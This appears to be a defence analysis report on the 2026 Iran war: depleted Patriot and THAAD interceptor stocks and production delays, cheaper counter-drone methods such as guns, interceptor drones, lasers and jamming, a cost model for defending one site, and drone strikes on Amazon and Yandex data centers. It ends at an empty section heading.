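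Published totals for the 2026 war differ widely, mostly because they count different things. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) says the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap*, citing CSIS, says the United States used more than 1,000 and received just 172 in fiscal year 2026.

| Patriot figure | What it counts | Source |
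|---|---|---|
| At least 1,700 | Fired by all coalition forces in the first five weeks | FPRI |
| More than 1,000 | Fired by U.S. forces before the fighting resumed in July | Axios |
| 600 to 650 a year | PAC-3 MSE production for all customers | FPRI; Park |
| 225 a year | Average U.S. orders over the past decade | Park |
| 172 | Deliveries to the United States in fiscal 2026 | Axios |
| 2,000 a year | Production goal for 2030 | Missile Matters |

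If the coalition fired exactly 1,700 Patriots, the allies fired fewer than 700 of them. On Hoffmann's assumptions, the UAE alone would have fired nearly 700 interceptors by the ceasefire, though some would have been THAADs. So the coalition probably fired well over 1,700 Patriots, unless Gulf crews fired fewer than 2.5 interceptors at each missile.

The figure of 172 deliveries is also hard to reconcile with Park, who says that about half of each year's output, or some 325 missiles, goes to the United States. Axios published the figure before the fiscal year ended, so it may be incomplete. It may also reflect small orders placed several years earlier.

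### What was left

By late July the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors, roughly a third of its prewar stock, according to CSIS estimates reported by Korte (2026) in Stars and Stripes. That implies a prewar stock of about 2,400. THAAD interceptors had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* rounds these estimates to under 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAADs. Army Times (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not confirmed the estimates.

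Other THAAD figures appear worse. Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* reported that CSIS had earlier estimated that U.S. forces used up to 290 interceptors. That would have left 162, fewer than CSIS counted in July, so either fewer were used or new deliveries made up the difference. The Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) gives a still higher share, up to 80 percent, but may have started from a smaller stock. Subtracting the 150 interceptors fired in June 2025 from the 534 delivered by 2025 leaves 384, and 290 is 76 percent of that.

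The July figures appear to be the latest public estimate of the whole U.S. stock. In late August a U.S. defense official and a NATO official called the shortage of advanced interceptors among U.S. forces in Europe "beyond critical," according to AP's *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). In September the Pentagon's inspector general contradicted President Trump's claims of full stocks, confirming that the war had led to "strategic inventory shortfalls," as quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon inspector general says $22.3B spent on Iran war munitions*. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) reports that U.S. forces had used $22.3 billion worth of munitions by June 30. That total includes bombs and attack missiles, so it can't be converted into a number of Patriots.

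Some officials deny that there is a problem. Mike Waltz, the U.S. ambassador to the United Nations, told NBC News in July that the military had everything it needed for the campaign. In the spring, Park had also found that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the main danger was a second war, especially with China, before the stocks recovered. But by July Park was warning that low stocks might force U.S. forces and their partners to take more risks with interceptions in the Iran war too.

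### Why factories take years

The Army asked for 3,203 Patriot interceptors in its 2027 budget, about 14 times its average order. The first should arrive in May 2029. Park divides the wait into three parts. After Congress provides the money, the Pentagon needs several months to negotiate a contract. The manufacturer then needs two to three years or more to deliver the first missile, and up to another year to deliver the rest of the order. For one air-launched missile in the 2027 budget, the three parts are 6, 36 and 11 months.

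Production capacity then limits how fast the missiles arrive. If half of production goes to the United States, 3,203 missiles would take almost ten years at 650 a year and just over three at 2,000 a year. The United States had also asked for 857 THAAD interceptors, which would take about nine years to produce at the current 96 a year and about two at the planned 400.

The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, which makes both interceptors, agreed on these production goals in January 2026, before the war. On July 29 the Army turned a one-year Patriot contract into a seven-year one. News reports valued it at about $58 billion, which includes a $4.76 billion contract the Pentagon had announced in April. Lockheed Martin (2026) put the modification alone at up to $53.86 billion. At about $4.5 million per missile, $58 billion would buy roughly 13,000 missiles, close to the Army's total goal of 13,773.

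On August 3 the Pentagon announced more agreements to triple Patriot production and quadruple THAAD production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). The target date for the Patriot is 2030 (Singsit, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output*). Cicurel expects full production of both missiles only in the early 2030s. Park cautions that a company with the capacity to build 2,000 missiles a year won't necessarily build that many.

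A factory can finish only as many missiles as it has parts for. Boeing makes the PAC-3's seeker, the radar in its nose, and has agreed to triple seeker production. If Lockheed Martin tripled its assembly capacity but Boeing increased seeker production by only half, the number of finished missiles could rise by only half.

The shortage of capacity goes back to the 1990s. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that after the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for short regional wars and told its suppliers to merge. The number of main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5. The remaining firms set up their factories to build a steady peacetime number cheaply, because spare capacity looked like waste. Munitions also did badly when competing for funding with ships and aircraft, which are visible for 30 years, whereas missiles are stored out of sight in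 bunkers.

Uneven orders made companies even less willing to expand. The United States bought over 100 THAAD interceptors in fiscal years 2018 and 2019, then asked for only 37 in 2026 but 857 in 2027. A company that builds a factory for 857 may have no orders to fill three years later. Delays in the federal budget are especially hard on the small firms that make components. By contrast, a multiyear contract kept the Navy's SM-6 orders steady at 125 a year from 2017 to 2023.

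CSIS's estimate that stocks will recover in 2029 therefore depends mostly on when orders already in the budget arrive. Recovery here means a return to the prewar level, which was already too low. In December 2025, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned of a missile defense shortage lasting into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. CSIS also assumed that the fighting would not resume, but it resumed in July, so recovery in 2029 now looks optimistic.

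This slow recovery can affect decisions about the war. Cicurel argues that if Iran can rearm before the defenders do, the United States and Israel have a reason to keep attacking now. But a longer campaign also uses more interceptors, so it makes sense only if it reduces Iran's launch capacity faster than it depletes the defenders' stocks.

### Making the stock last longer

A commander who can't get more interceptors can fire fewer at each incoming weapon or let some through. In the table, a defender has 500 interceptors that hit 80 percent of the time, and ten missiles arrive every day. Six are heading for sites on the defended asset list and four for less important places.

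| Policy | Interceptors used per day | Days the stock lasts | Hits per day on listed sites | Hits per day elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 shots at every missile | 25 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Two shots at every missile | 20 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| One shot at every missile | 10 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 shots at the six, none at the four | 15 | 33 | 0.14 | 4 |

Firing one shot at each missile instead of 2.5 makes the stock last two and a half times as long, but lets through more than eight times as many missiles. Ignoring the four missiles a day aimed at less important sites adds 13 days without any extra hits on the listed sites, but unlisted sites then take four hits a day instead of one every ten days.

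Israel used the last policy in March, letting some cluster bomblets fall, and U.S. forces used it in July, letting some weapons through when no American lives seemed to be at risk. Israel reportedly told Washington in March that it was running critically low on interceptors for ballistic missiles. Israeli officials denied it, but hours after the report the government approved 2.6 billion shekels in emergency defense purchases. Cicurel takes the approval as a sign that the shortage was serious.

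Defenders can also use older interceptors. Middle East Eye reported that photographs of debris suggested crews in the Gulf were firing PAC-2s. Factories make about 300 GEM-Ts, the latest type of PAC-2, each year, and a new plant in Germany should help raise that to about 420 by 2027.

The Navy fired fewer SM-3s and SM-6s than it might have because its ships were in the Arabian Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, too far from most of the missiles Iran fired at the Gulf states. Park concludes there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD for ballistic missile defense.

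### Who gets the next missile

About half of the Patriot missiles produced go to the United States, so Ukraine and 17 other countries share roughly 325 a year. President Zelensky reportedly wanted 300 for Ukraine alone by this winter. Allies have ordered nearly 1,900 of the current model since 2020, equal to almost six years of their share, and the Gulf states now want to replace the missiles they fired.

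In one weekend in the spring of 2026, Russia fired 30 ballistic and three hypersonic missiles at Ukraine. At 2.5 Patriot interceptors per missile, stopping them would have taken about 83 interceptors, or nearly seven weeks of world production. Ukraine has received about 600 since 2022. In a letter asking Trump for more, Zelensky described the pain of seeing "Patriot batteries with no missiles loaded."

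The United States can have its own interceptor orders filled before those of its allies. Earlier budget documents showed no THAAD deliveries to U.S. forces from August 2023 to April 2027, because the factory was filling foreign orders, including 360 interceptors for Saudi Arabia. The latest documents show deliveries to the United States throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon put its own needs first. Park expects that Ukraine's Patriot deliveries may also be delayed. CSIS warned in 2025 that allies whose orders are postponed may buy from other suppliers. Building more missiles abroad could ease the problem, and Lockheed Martin is considering production in Germany, probably with the German company Diehl (Sprenger 2026, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*).

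The interceptor shortage is most serious for Taiwan. It is waiting for almost $30 billion in U.S. arms, including Patriot interceptors, and some of its officials fear a conflict with China as early as 2027, two years before U.S. stocks are due to recover. Ukraine can receive missiles by land during its war, but Taiwan is an island, and its deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, told Axios that resupply would be very difficult if China invaded. Taiwan would then have to rely mostly on the interceptors it already had.

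## Cheaper ways to stop drones: guns, interceptor drones, lasers and jamming

A stock of Patriot missiles lasts longer if crews never have to fire one at a drone. Ukraine now shoots down most of Russia's propeller-driven drones with guns, shoulder-fired missiles and small interceptor drones, according to *Four Years On* (2026), an analysis by Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. These weapons are cheap enough to use every night. But most of them cover only a small area, so a defender needs many of them, plus crews and sensors to locate the drones.

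Most of the figures in the table are round numbers from general published descriptions.

| Method | Approximate reach | Cost of a shot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy machine gun | 1 to 2 km | A few dollars a round | Drones that fly too high |
| Radar-guided cannon (Gepard, Skynex) | 3 to 4 km | $10,000 to $20,000 a burst | Small coverage, expensive gun |
| APKWS guided rocket | Several km | $25,000 to $35,000 | Cloud, which blocks its laser |
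| Coyote small missile | 10 km or more | $100,000 to $125,000 | Price |
| Interceptor drone | Up to about 25 km for a common type | $1,000 to $5,000 | Jet-powered drones, jamming |
| Laser | Up to 10 km | A few cents to a few dollars | Haze, one target at a time |
| High-power microwave | About 1 km | A few cents | Very short reach |
| Satellite-navigation jamming | A few km to tens of km | Almost nothing | Better antennas, cameras |

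### Guns and mobile teams

Ukraine's simplest defense is a heavy machine gun on a pickup truck, with a spotlight and a thermal sight. When Shaheds first appeared in 2022, the Soviet radars Ukraine relied on were built for faster, more visible targets and had trouble detecting them. Crews listened for the engine's low buzz instead, according to Terzi and Khomovska (2026), a study for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research center. By 2025 Ukraine had automated the listening with Sky Fortress, a network of more than 14,000 acoustic sensors that track drones and help direct the gun crews. The sensors cost $400 to $1,000 each, or $5.6 million to $14 million in total, about as much as one to three Patriot interceptors.

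A team that fires 1,000 rounds at $4 each to bring down a drone spends only $4,000. But a drone heading for a target deep inside Ukraine is very unlikely to pass within reach of any one team. If each team covers a 4 km strip of a 1,000 km border and stops one in five of the drones that cross it, a single line takes 250 teams and stops 20 percent of the drones. Five lines, one behind another, take 1,250 teams and stop 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Bronk accordingly finds that these defenses are cheap in equipment and ammunition but need many people. Defending a power station with a gun beside it is easier, because every drone aimed at the station has to fly toward the gun.

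Russia can evade machine guns by flying its drones higher. According to the 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025), mobile gun teams did well while Shaheds flew below 1 km. Many drones later cruised at 2 km or more. Interceptor drones downed nine of the 16 Shaheds that the corps shot down during most of September 2025.

Cannons can reach higher. The German Gepard is an armored vehicle with its own radar and two 35 mm guns. The newer Skynex also fires 35 mm rounds, which burst just ahead of the drone and release more than 150 metal pellets, so a near miss is enough. At roughly $600 a round, a burst of 24 costs about $14,400. If a kill takes two bursts, the ammunition costs about $29,000, slightly less than a Shahed.

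The gun itself is much more expensive. Rheinmetall valued an order for two of its Skynex systems, each with several guns, at about €182 million, or roughly $95 million per system. A system that destroys 500 drones in its lifetime adds $190,000 to the cost of each kill, and one that destroys 50 adds $1.9 million. A system at a site that drones rarely attack will therefore cost more per kill than NASAMS.

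### Guided rockets and small missiles

The APKWS kit adds a laser seeker to an ordinary 70 mm rocket. Someone has to keep a laser pointed at the drone until the rocket hits, which requires a clear view. The rocket costs about $30,000, roughly as much as the Shahed it destroys. Ukrainian F-16 pilots use the rocket, which the U.S. military calls the AGR-20, to save their missiles for shooting down cruise missiles.

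Coyote is a small jet-powered missile with a radar seeker. It can work through cloud and reaches farther than the rocket. But a crew that fires two at each drone, as the operators at Al Tanf did, spends $200,000 to $250,000 per drone. That is six or seven times the price of a Shahed, but less than a quarter of the price of a single NASAMS missile, which Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts at slightly over $1 million.

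### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that a pilot steers into the attacker, or close enough to set off a charge beside it. Radar and acoustic sensors direct the pilot to the target, and a camera in the interceptor's nose guides the final approach. Sting, a widely used Ukrainian model, flies at over 300 km/h and costs about $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

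Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the government's defense technology incubator Brave1, said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* that by May 2026 more than 150 companies were making them and could together produce over 2,000 a day. At $3,000 each, a day's output costs $6 million, the price of one and a third Patriot missiles.

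These drones quickly became Ukraine's main weapon against Shaheds. In February 2026 they accounted for a third of all the kills Ukraine's air force recorded, and over 70 percent of Shahed kills around Kyiv. In Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said their share of Shahed kills had doubled in four months. Hrytseniuk said in May that they were destroying most Shaheds. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026), a defense ministry adviser said one model, the P1-Sun, had brought down more than 3,000 of them since January.

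The cost per kill for interceptor drones depends on their success rate, and reported rates differ. President Zelensky has said that over 60 percent of interceptors succeed. Ukraine's commander in chief reported about 6,300 sorties and just over 1,500 kills in February, which is 24 percent, or 4.2 sorties per kill. Zelensky's figure may leave out flights in which the pilot never found a target, and some of those drones may have returned and been flown again. At $3,000 to $5,000 per interceptor, a kill costs $5,000 to $8,300 at the 60 percent rate, or $12,600 to $21,000 at the 24 percent rate if every sortie uses up a drone. Even the highest of these figures is below the $35,000 price of a Shahed.

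Ukraine seems to have more interceptors than it can use. Front-line units received over 1,500 a day in December and January, or more than 42,000 every 28 days, but flew only 6,300 sorties in February. Some drones probably went into reserve, and the official count may omit flights against small drones at the front. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) also reports that production is two to three times what the country needs. A drone commander who goes by Phoenix told Air Force Times that his unit needed better radar. Hrytseniuk likewise says that "interceptors themselves do nothing." A buyer also has to pay for sensors, control software, radio links and trained pilots.

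Accounts differ on how much pilots do. Phoenix said in March that his pilots mostly flew by hand because AI features sometimes failed. Two months later, Hrytseniuk said that in most cases the system acts by itself while a person watches and can cancel, because waiting for human decisions lowers the hit rate. The two may have been describing different models.

Russia has fitted some Shaheds with rear-facing infrared lights to blind interceptors' cameras, and a few with air-to-air missiles. It also jams the interceptors' radio links. Pilots can work from a distant shelter, but only while the connection holds. When SpaceX cut off Russian forces' Starlink satellite terminals in February, some Ukrainian units lost their connection too. New restrictions on American satellite services that autumn again threatened the defense, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite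 Starlink disruptions* (2026).

### When the target has a jet engine

The speed of jet-powered drones has weakened interceptor drones more than any of those measures. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h is 115 km/h faster than an ordinary Shahed, so it can catch one that is already 5 km past it in under three minutes. It cannot catch a jet-powered drone flying away at 400 km/h, so the pilot has to meet that drone head-on, and the two close at almost 200 meters a second. A pilot who first sees the target at 500 meters has two and a half seconds to steer.

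A jet-powered drone also leaves less time for a second try. If radar detects a drone 15 km from a site and the crew needs one minute to launch, the interceptor meets an ordinary Shahed about 7 km out and a jet-powered one less than 4 km out.

The defenders have partly caught up. President Zelensky said on September 28 that Ukraine was stopping an average of 57 percent of jet-powered drones in large raids. Two days later it stopped 146 of 174 in one daytime raid, a record 84 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The rate for all of October was 66 percent. In the last full week of November it was 77 percent, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). The defenders failed to shoot down 255 jet-powered drones that week and about 70 others. Those rates imply that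 jet-powered drones made up about 60 percent of the launches and nearly 80 percent of the drones that got through.

New interceptors account for only part of the improvement. F-16 and Mirage fighters and mobile gun teams also shoot down jet-powered drones (Murdoch 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on August 21 and can land for reuse if it finds no target. At least two companies were testing jet-powered interceptors in early June, according to *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan 2026). At the end of September, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said that the new models worked and that the difficulty was making enough of them before the worst of the winter.

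Jet engines also make each attacking drone more expensive. One engineer told the Kyiv Independent that his team's prototypes of faster interceptors cost little more than its current ones. If that holds in mass production, Russia will have spent a lot on jet engines for an advantage that lasts only a few months.

### Exports to the Gulf

The Gulf states and the United States began the 2026 war without enough weapons designed to stop Shaheds. Missile Matters noted that in the first week, drones got past their aircraft and hit targets such as the U.S. embassy in Riyadh. The United States sent Merops, an American interceptor drone that its makers had improved in Ukraine, to the region. Ukrainian interceptors and specialists also went to help protect U.S. bases, although President Trump had said in March that America didn't need Ukraine's help with drone defense.

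In April Ukraine signed ten-year drone agreements with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. They cover joint production and shared technology as well as sales, according to ORF Middle East, which also reports that Ukrainian operators claim to stop 97 percent of Shaheds with interceptor drones. Hrytseniuk gave the same figure in May for one very large raid, but his count included drones stopped by any weapon. A Gulf buyer shouldn't expect to stop 97 percent with interceptor drones alone.

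Defenders have less depth in the Gulf than in Ukraine. A drone flying to Kyiv may pass several belts of defenders on land, while one crossing the Gulf can reach a coastal plant minutes after crossing the shore. Hrytseniuk says Ukraine handles a similar problem at Odesa, on the Black Sea, with winged interceptors that circle for hours over a wide area and small ones that wait for whatever reaches the last few kilometers. He thinks the United States and its allies need at least ten types of interceptor, including some for very high targets and some for decoys.

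### Fighters, helicopters and gunships

Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 2,500 long-range drones. Their pilots now prefer cannon fire and guided rockets to missiles, which cost far more. In the earlier example of twelve U.S. fighters, each kill cost about $645,000 with $500,000 missiles. With equally accurate $30,000 rockets, it would cost $57,500, and flying the fighters would account for over a third of that.

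Flight hours then become the scarcest resource. Russia builds more than 6,000 long-range drones a month. If fighters had to destroy 6,000 a month and each one took an hour of flying, a fleet of 40 would need to fly 150 hours per aircraft every month. About 20 is normal in a Western air force. Bronk judges that Ukraine's use of its fighters is already unsustainable, because the aircraft can fly only a limited number of hours before they need months of factory maintenance.

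Shooting down drones from a fighter is also dangerous. The jet closes on a slow drone very fast, and the pilot has to get near enough to see it, then fly past the explosion. Bronk describes the risk from fragments in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026). In June 2025 the F-16 pilot Maksym Ustymenko died after the last of seven targets he shot down that night damaged his jet.

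Bronk favors helicopters and propeller planes armed with machine guns. Volunteers fly some of these aircraft, which can match a Shahed's speed and fire from beside it. If a light plane costs $2,000 an hour to fly and shoots down one drone an hour, each kill costs $2,000 plus ammunition. But these aircraft are too slow to chase jet-powered drones, so fighter jets still have to deal with many of those.

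### Lasers and microwaves

A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone until something fails, such as a wing or a fuel tank. Israel's Iron Beam, the best-known example, can reach targets up to 10 km away, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Each shot uses only a few cents' worth of electricity, and the weapon can fire as long as it has power and cooling, but cooling is a serious limit. In Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*, a specialist, Kalisky, explains that only 30 percent of the energy goes into the beam. A 100-kilowatt beam therefore needs about 333 kilowatts of power and produces 233 kilowatts of heat, which the system must remove while firing.

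Weather weakens the beam before it arrives. The share of light that crosses a distance R is about

e^(−3.9 × R ÷ V),

where V is how far a person can see. If visibility is 20 km, 38 percent of the light reaches a drone 5 km away. If haze cuts visibility to 5 km, only 2 percent does. The formula is for visible light, and Iron Beam's infrared beam should do somewhat better in haze, but dust and humidity are common in the Gulf. ORF Middle East notes that critics have called the lasers at U.S. bases in Iraq "cumbersome and ineffective."

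A laser can also attack only one drone at a time. If destroying a drone takes five seconds and turning to the next takes two, a laser can destroy 27 ordinary Shaheds that arrive together, since they spend 195 seconds within 10 km of it. Jet-powered drones flying at 400 km/h spend 90 seconds within that distance, so the laser can destroy 12. If haze halves the laser's reach, those numbers fall to 13 and 6. A site that expects 100 ordinary Shaheds at once would need at least four lasers on a clear day and eight on a hazy one.

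Israel's Iron Beam laser has a limited combat record. Prototypes shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in autumn 2024, and the defense ministry announced in December 2025 that the finished system had been deployed. When the Iran war began two months later, Calcalist found that the laser had not intercepted anything. The military acknowledged on March 12 that it wasn't using Iron Beam regularly. The air force later said it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

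Army Recognition's *Israel's Iron Beam laser linked to first combat intercepts of Hezbollah rockets* describes media reports that the laser shot down rockets from Lebanon in March. Those reports relied on unnamed defense sources and video, and Israel's military didn't formally confirm them. The laser could have shot down a few rockets without being in regular use. Lasers had little effect on how many of Iran's weapons got through in 2026. Israel now plans to use them alongside Iron Dome, and it rehearsed this in a drill on June 29 (The Jerusalem Post (2026)).

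High-power microwave weapons could remove the need to engage drones one at a time. They send out a burst of radio energy that can disrupt or burn out the electronics of every drone in the beam. In a demonstration in Indiana in August 2025, the American company Epirus brought down 49 small quadcopters at once. A Shahed is a harder target because it is larger and its maker can shield the electronics with metal. The burst also weakens quickly with distance, so it only works within about a kilometer, and a diving Shahed that loses its electronics at that range may still hit a large plant.

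### Jamming and deceiving satellite navigation

Long-range drones steer mainly by satellite navigation, such as the American GPS or the Russian GLONASS. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, so their signals are extremely weak when they arrive. A transmitter 10 km from the drone is 2,000 times closer than a satellite, which makes its signal 4 million times stronger for the same power. Jamming covers the satellite signals with noise, so the drone can no longer use them to find its position. Spoofing sends false satellite signals that make the drone calculate the wrong position and turn the wrong way. Ukraine's Pokrova network spoofs drones over large areas.

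Jamming was for a while one of Ukraine's most effective defenses. Of about 2,000 long-range drones that Russia launched in October 2024, Ukraine reported shooting down nearly 1,200 and losing track of about 740 more, or 37 percent of the total. The 740 is an upper limit on how many drones jamming stopped, because it includes decoys that ran out of fuel and crashed. Many official reports since then have combined the two counts. For example, the figure of 84 percent for jet-powered drones stopped by Ukraine on September 30, 2026, covers drones "shot down or jammed," so it doesn't show how well jamming works against the newest models.

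Jamming probably works less well now, because Russia has fitted its drones with antennas that combine several receiving elements to cancel signals from the direction of a jammer. An antenna with n elements can cancel signals from at most n − 1 directions. Terzi and Khomovska report that Russian drones went from 8 elements to 16 in 2024 and 2025, which raises the maximum number of jammers they can resist at once from 7 to 15. To overwhelm the newer antenna, a defender needs roughly twice as many transmitters, spread out around the site.

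A drone can also navigate without satellites by using inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's measured accelerations, but small errors add up. If the measurement is off by a constant a, the position is off by ½ × a × t² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 meters per second squared, an ordinary Shahed that loses its satellite signal 5 km from the target drifts about 50 meters before it arrives. If it loses the signal 20 km out, it drifts 800 meters. A jet-powered drone covers those 20 km in three minutes and drifts only 160 meters, so it could still land inside a refinery. Jamming therefore has to begin far from the site to protect it, and farther still for faster drones.

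Some drones remove even that error by using a camera to compare the ground below with stored images or to recognize the target itself. They need no radio signal, so a jammer can't interfere with this guidance, although fog or smoke can. Other drones carry a camera and a mobile-phone modem, so an operator can correct the course over the defender's own phone network. Russia also used Starlink terminals for this in early 2026, until SpaceX began blocking them on February 1 at Ukraine's request.

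Jamming affects everyone nearby who uses the same signals. In 2024 Israel's jamming made phones in Tel Aviv show their location as Beirut. Russian regions now often switch off mobile internet during drone alerts, which also stops card payments and taxi apps. Phone networks and power grids take precise time from navigation satellites, so an operator should check that a plant has its own clocks before jamming satellite signals over it.

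Jamming is most dangerous to aircraft. On December 25, 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost satellite navigation as it approached Grozny, where Russian forces were defending against Ukrainian drones. A Russian air defense missile then damaged the jet, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The missile caused the crash, but the jamming had made it harder for the crew to land and to leave the area. A drone that jamming sends off course still carries its warhead and may come down on homes.

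### A site facing 100 drones

Suppose 100 ordinary Shaheds, worth $3.5 million in total, attack one power station. The station's last defense is a battery that fires $1 million missiles, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, and has time for a second shot at any drone it misses. In front of the battery, interceptor drones stop 70 percent of the attackers, using 4.2 sorties per kill at $3,000 per sortie. Guns then fire two $14,000 bursts at each remaining drone and stop half of them. Against jet-powered drones, the same number of interceptor sorties stops only 30 percent, and the guns stop 25 percent of the rest. These rates are assumptions, chosen to be plausible given Ukraine's results.

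The last column shows what happens if the battery has only 24 missiles loaded and can't reload during the raid.

| Defense | Drones that reach the missile battery | Missiles needed | Cost | Average leakers, enough missiles | Average leakers, 24 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles only | 100 | 120 | $120 million | 4 | 81 |
| Interceptor drones, guns, then missiles | 15 | 18 | $20 million | 0.6 | 0.7 |
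| The same, against jet-powered drones | 53 | 63 | $66 million | 2.1 | 33 |
| Interceptor drones and guns, no missiles | – | 0 | $1.7 million | 15 | 15 |

The cheap layers cut the cost from $120 million to $20 million, and they matter even more when missiles are scarce. A battery with 24 missiles lets 81 drones through by itself but fewer than one, on average, with the cheap layers in front. An owner who can afford either the missiles or the cheap layers, but not both, is better off buying the interceptor drones and guns, which let 15 drones through but cost less than two missiles. Fifteen hits could still close the plant, and reducing that number to one or none requires the missiles too.

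The cost column doesn't include personnel. The interceptor drones have to fly about 294 sorties. If the raid lasts two hours and each crew can launch every 15 minutes, the site needs 37 crews on duty, and more to relieve them the next night. Some crews can work from another city and serve several sites, provided those sites aren't attacked at the same time. Automated turrets may also reduce the number of crews needed. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in early November that such turrets in private air defense units had destroyed over 60 targets.

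The cheap layers can also fail together, because fog, jamming or the loss of one radar could stop both the interceptor pilots and the gunners. If that happens on one night in twenty, the average number of drones that get through a defense with 24 missiles rises from 0.7 to 4.7. A thermal camera or an acoustic network that works without the main radar would cost little compared with the missiles.

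### What still needs a Patriot

A ballistic missile falling at 2 km a second crosses a gun's 4 km range in two seconds. An interceptor drone flies about 170 meters in that time. The missile crosses a laser's range in five seconds, and its warhead is already protected against the heat of reentry. Jamming may throw off a missile that uses satellite navigation, but the missile still comes down somewhere near the target. RUSI notes that in Ukraine only the Patriot and the French-Italian SAMP/T offer an effective defense against ballistic missiles, and Hrytseniuk himself says that interceptor drones will never replace the Patriot.

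In June 2026, Ukraine stopped 90 percent of drones but 41 percent of ballistic missiles, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which helps publish Welsch's newsletter. During the large strikes on Kyiv that summer, it stopped 93 to 96 percent of drones. It stopped none of the ballistic missiles in the July 6 attack, and the foundation takes this as a sign that Ukraine was critically short of interceptors. Russia fired at least 126 ballistic missiles in July, the most in any month of the war.

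## The data centers hit in 2026

In 2026 drones wholly or partly disabled three Amazon data centers in the Gulf and three data centers in Russia owned by the internet company Yandex. Most data centers have high fences, controlled entrances and security cameras, but these are meant to stop people on the ground, as Kahn explains in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). There are no reports that any of the six had its own air defenses, so they depended on whatever protected the surrounding area.

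### Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, groups its data centers into regions. Its regions in the UAE and Bahrain each have three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, far enough from the other zones that a single fire or power failure shouldn't shut down two zones. Customers who keep copies of their work in several zones can keep operating if one fails.

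Before sunrise on March 1, Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. But w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates the second strike in the UAE and the one in Bahrain to March 2. At first Amazon said only that "objects" had struck one building and started a fire. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* reported that firefighters shut off the power and the generators while they put it out. Amazon took nearly 36 hours to name drones as the cause, according to The Stack. In that statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said that the strikes had damaged structures and disrupted power, and that fire suppression had caused water damage.

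Two of the three Emirati zones were badly impaired, so a copy in a second zone was no longer a reliable backup. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, and so did payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region.

By March 3, the UAE's defenses had stopped 93 percent of the drones detected, and only 57 had gotten through. If one drone hit each of the two Amazon buildings, those two made up about one in 400 of all the drones detected. Defenses that stop 93 percent of drones still protect a single building poorly if an attacker sends many drones at it. If ten drones head for one building and each has a 7 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 52 percent (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

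It isn't certain that Iran singled these buildings out, but RUSI thinks it highly likely, because Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data center is a large target. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain strike was deliberate and was meant to reveal how such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. On April 2, however, Iran's Revolutionary Guards called a later strike on Amazon in Bahrain their "first action" against such firms, as China Daily (2026) reported. That seems to conflict with the Fars account, though the Guards may have meant the first in a new round of retaliation. Direct hits on two of one company's buildings within about a day are hard to explain by chance, so RUSI is probably right about the UAE. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and outsiders don't know whether the U.S. military lost any computing capacity.

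### Repairs under fire

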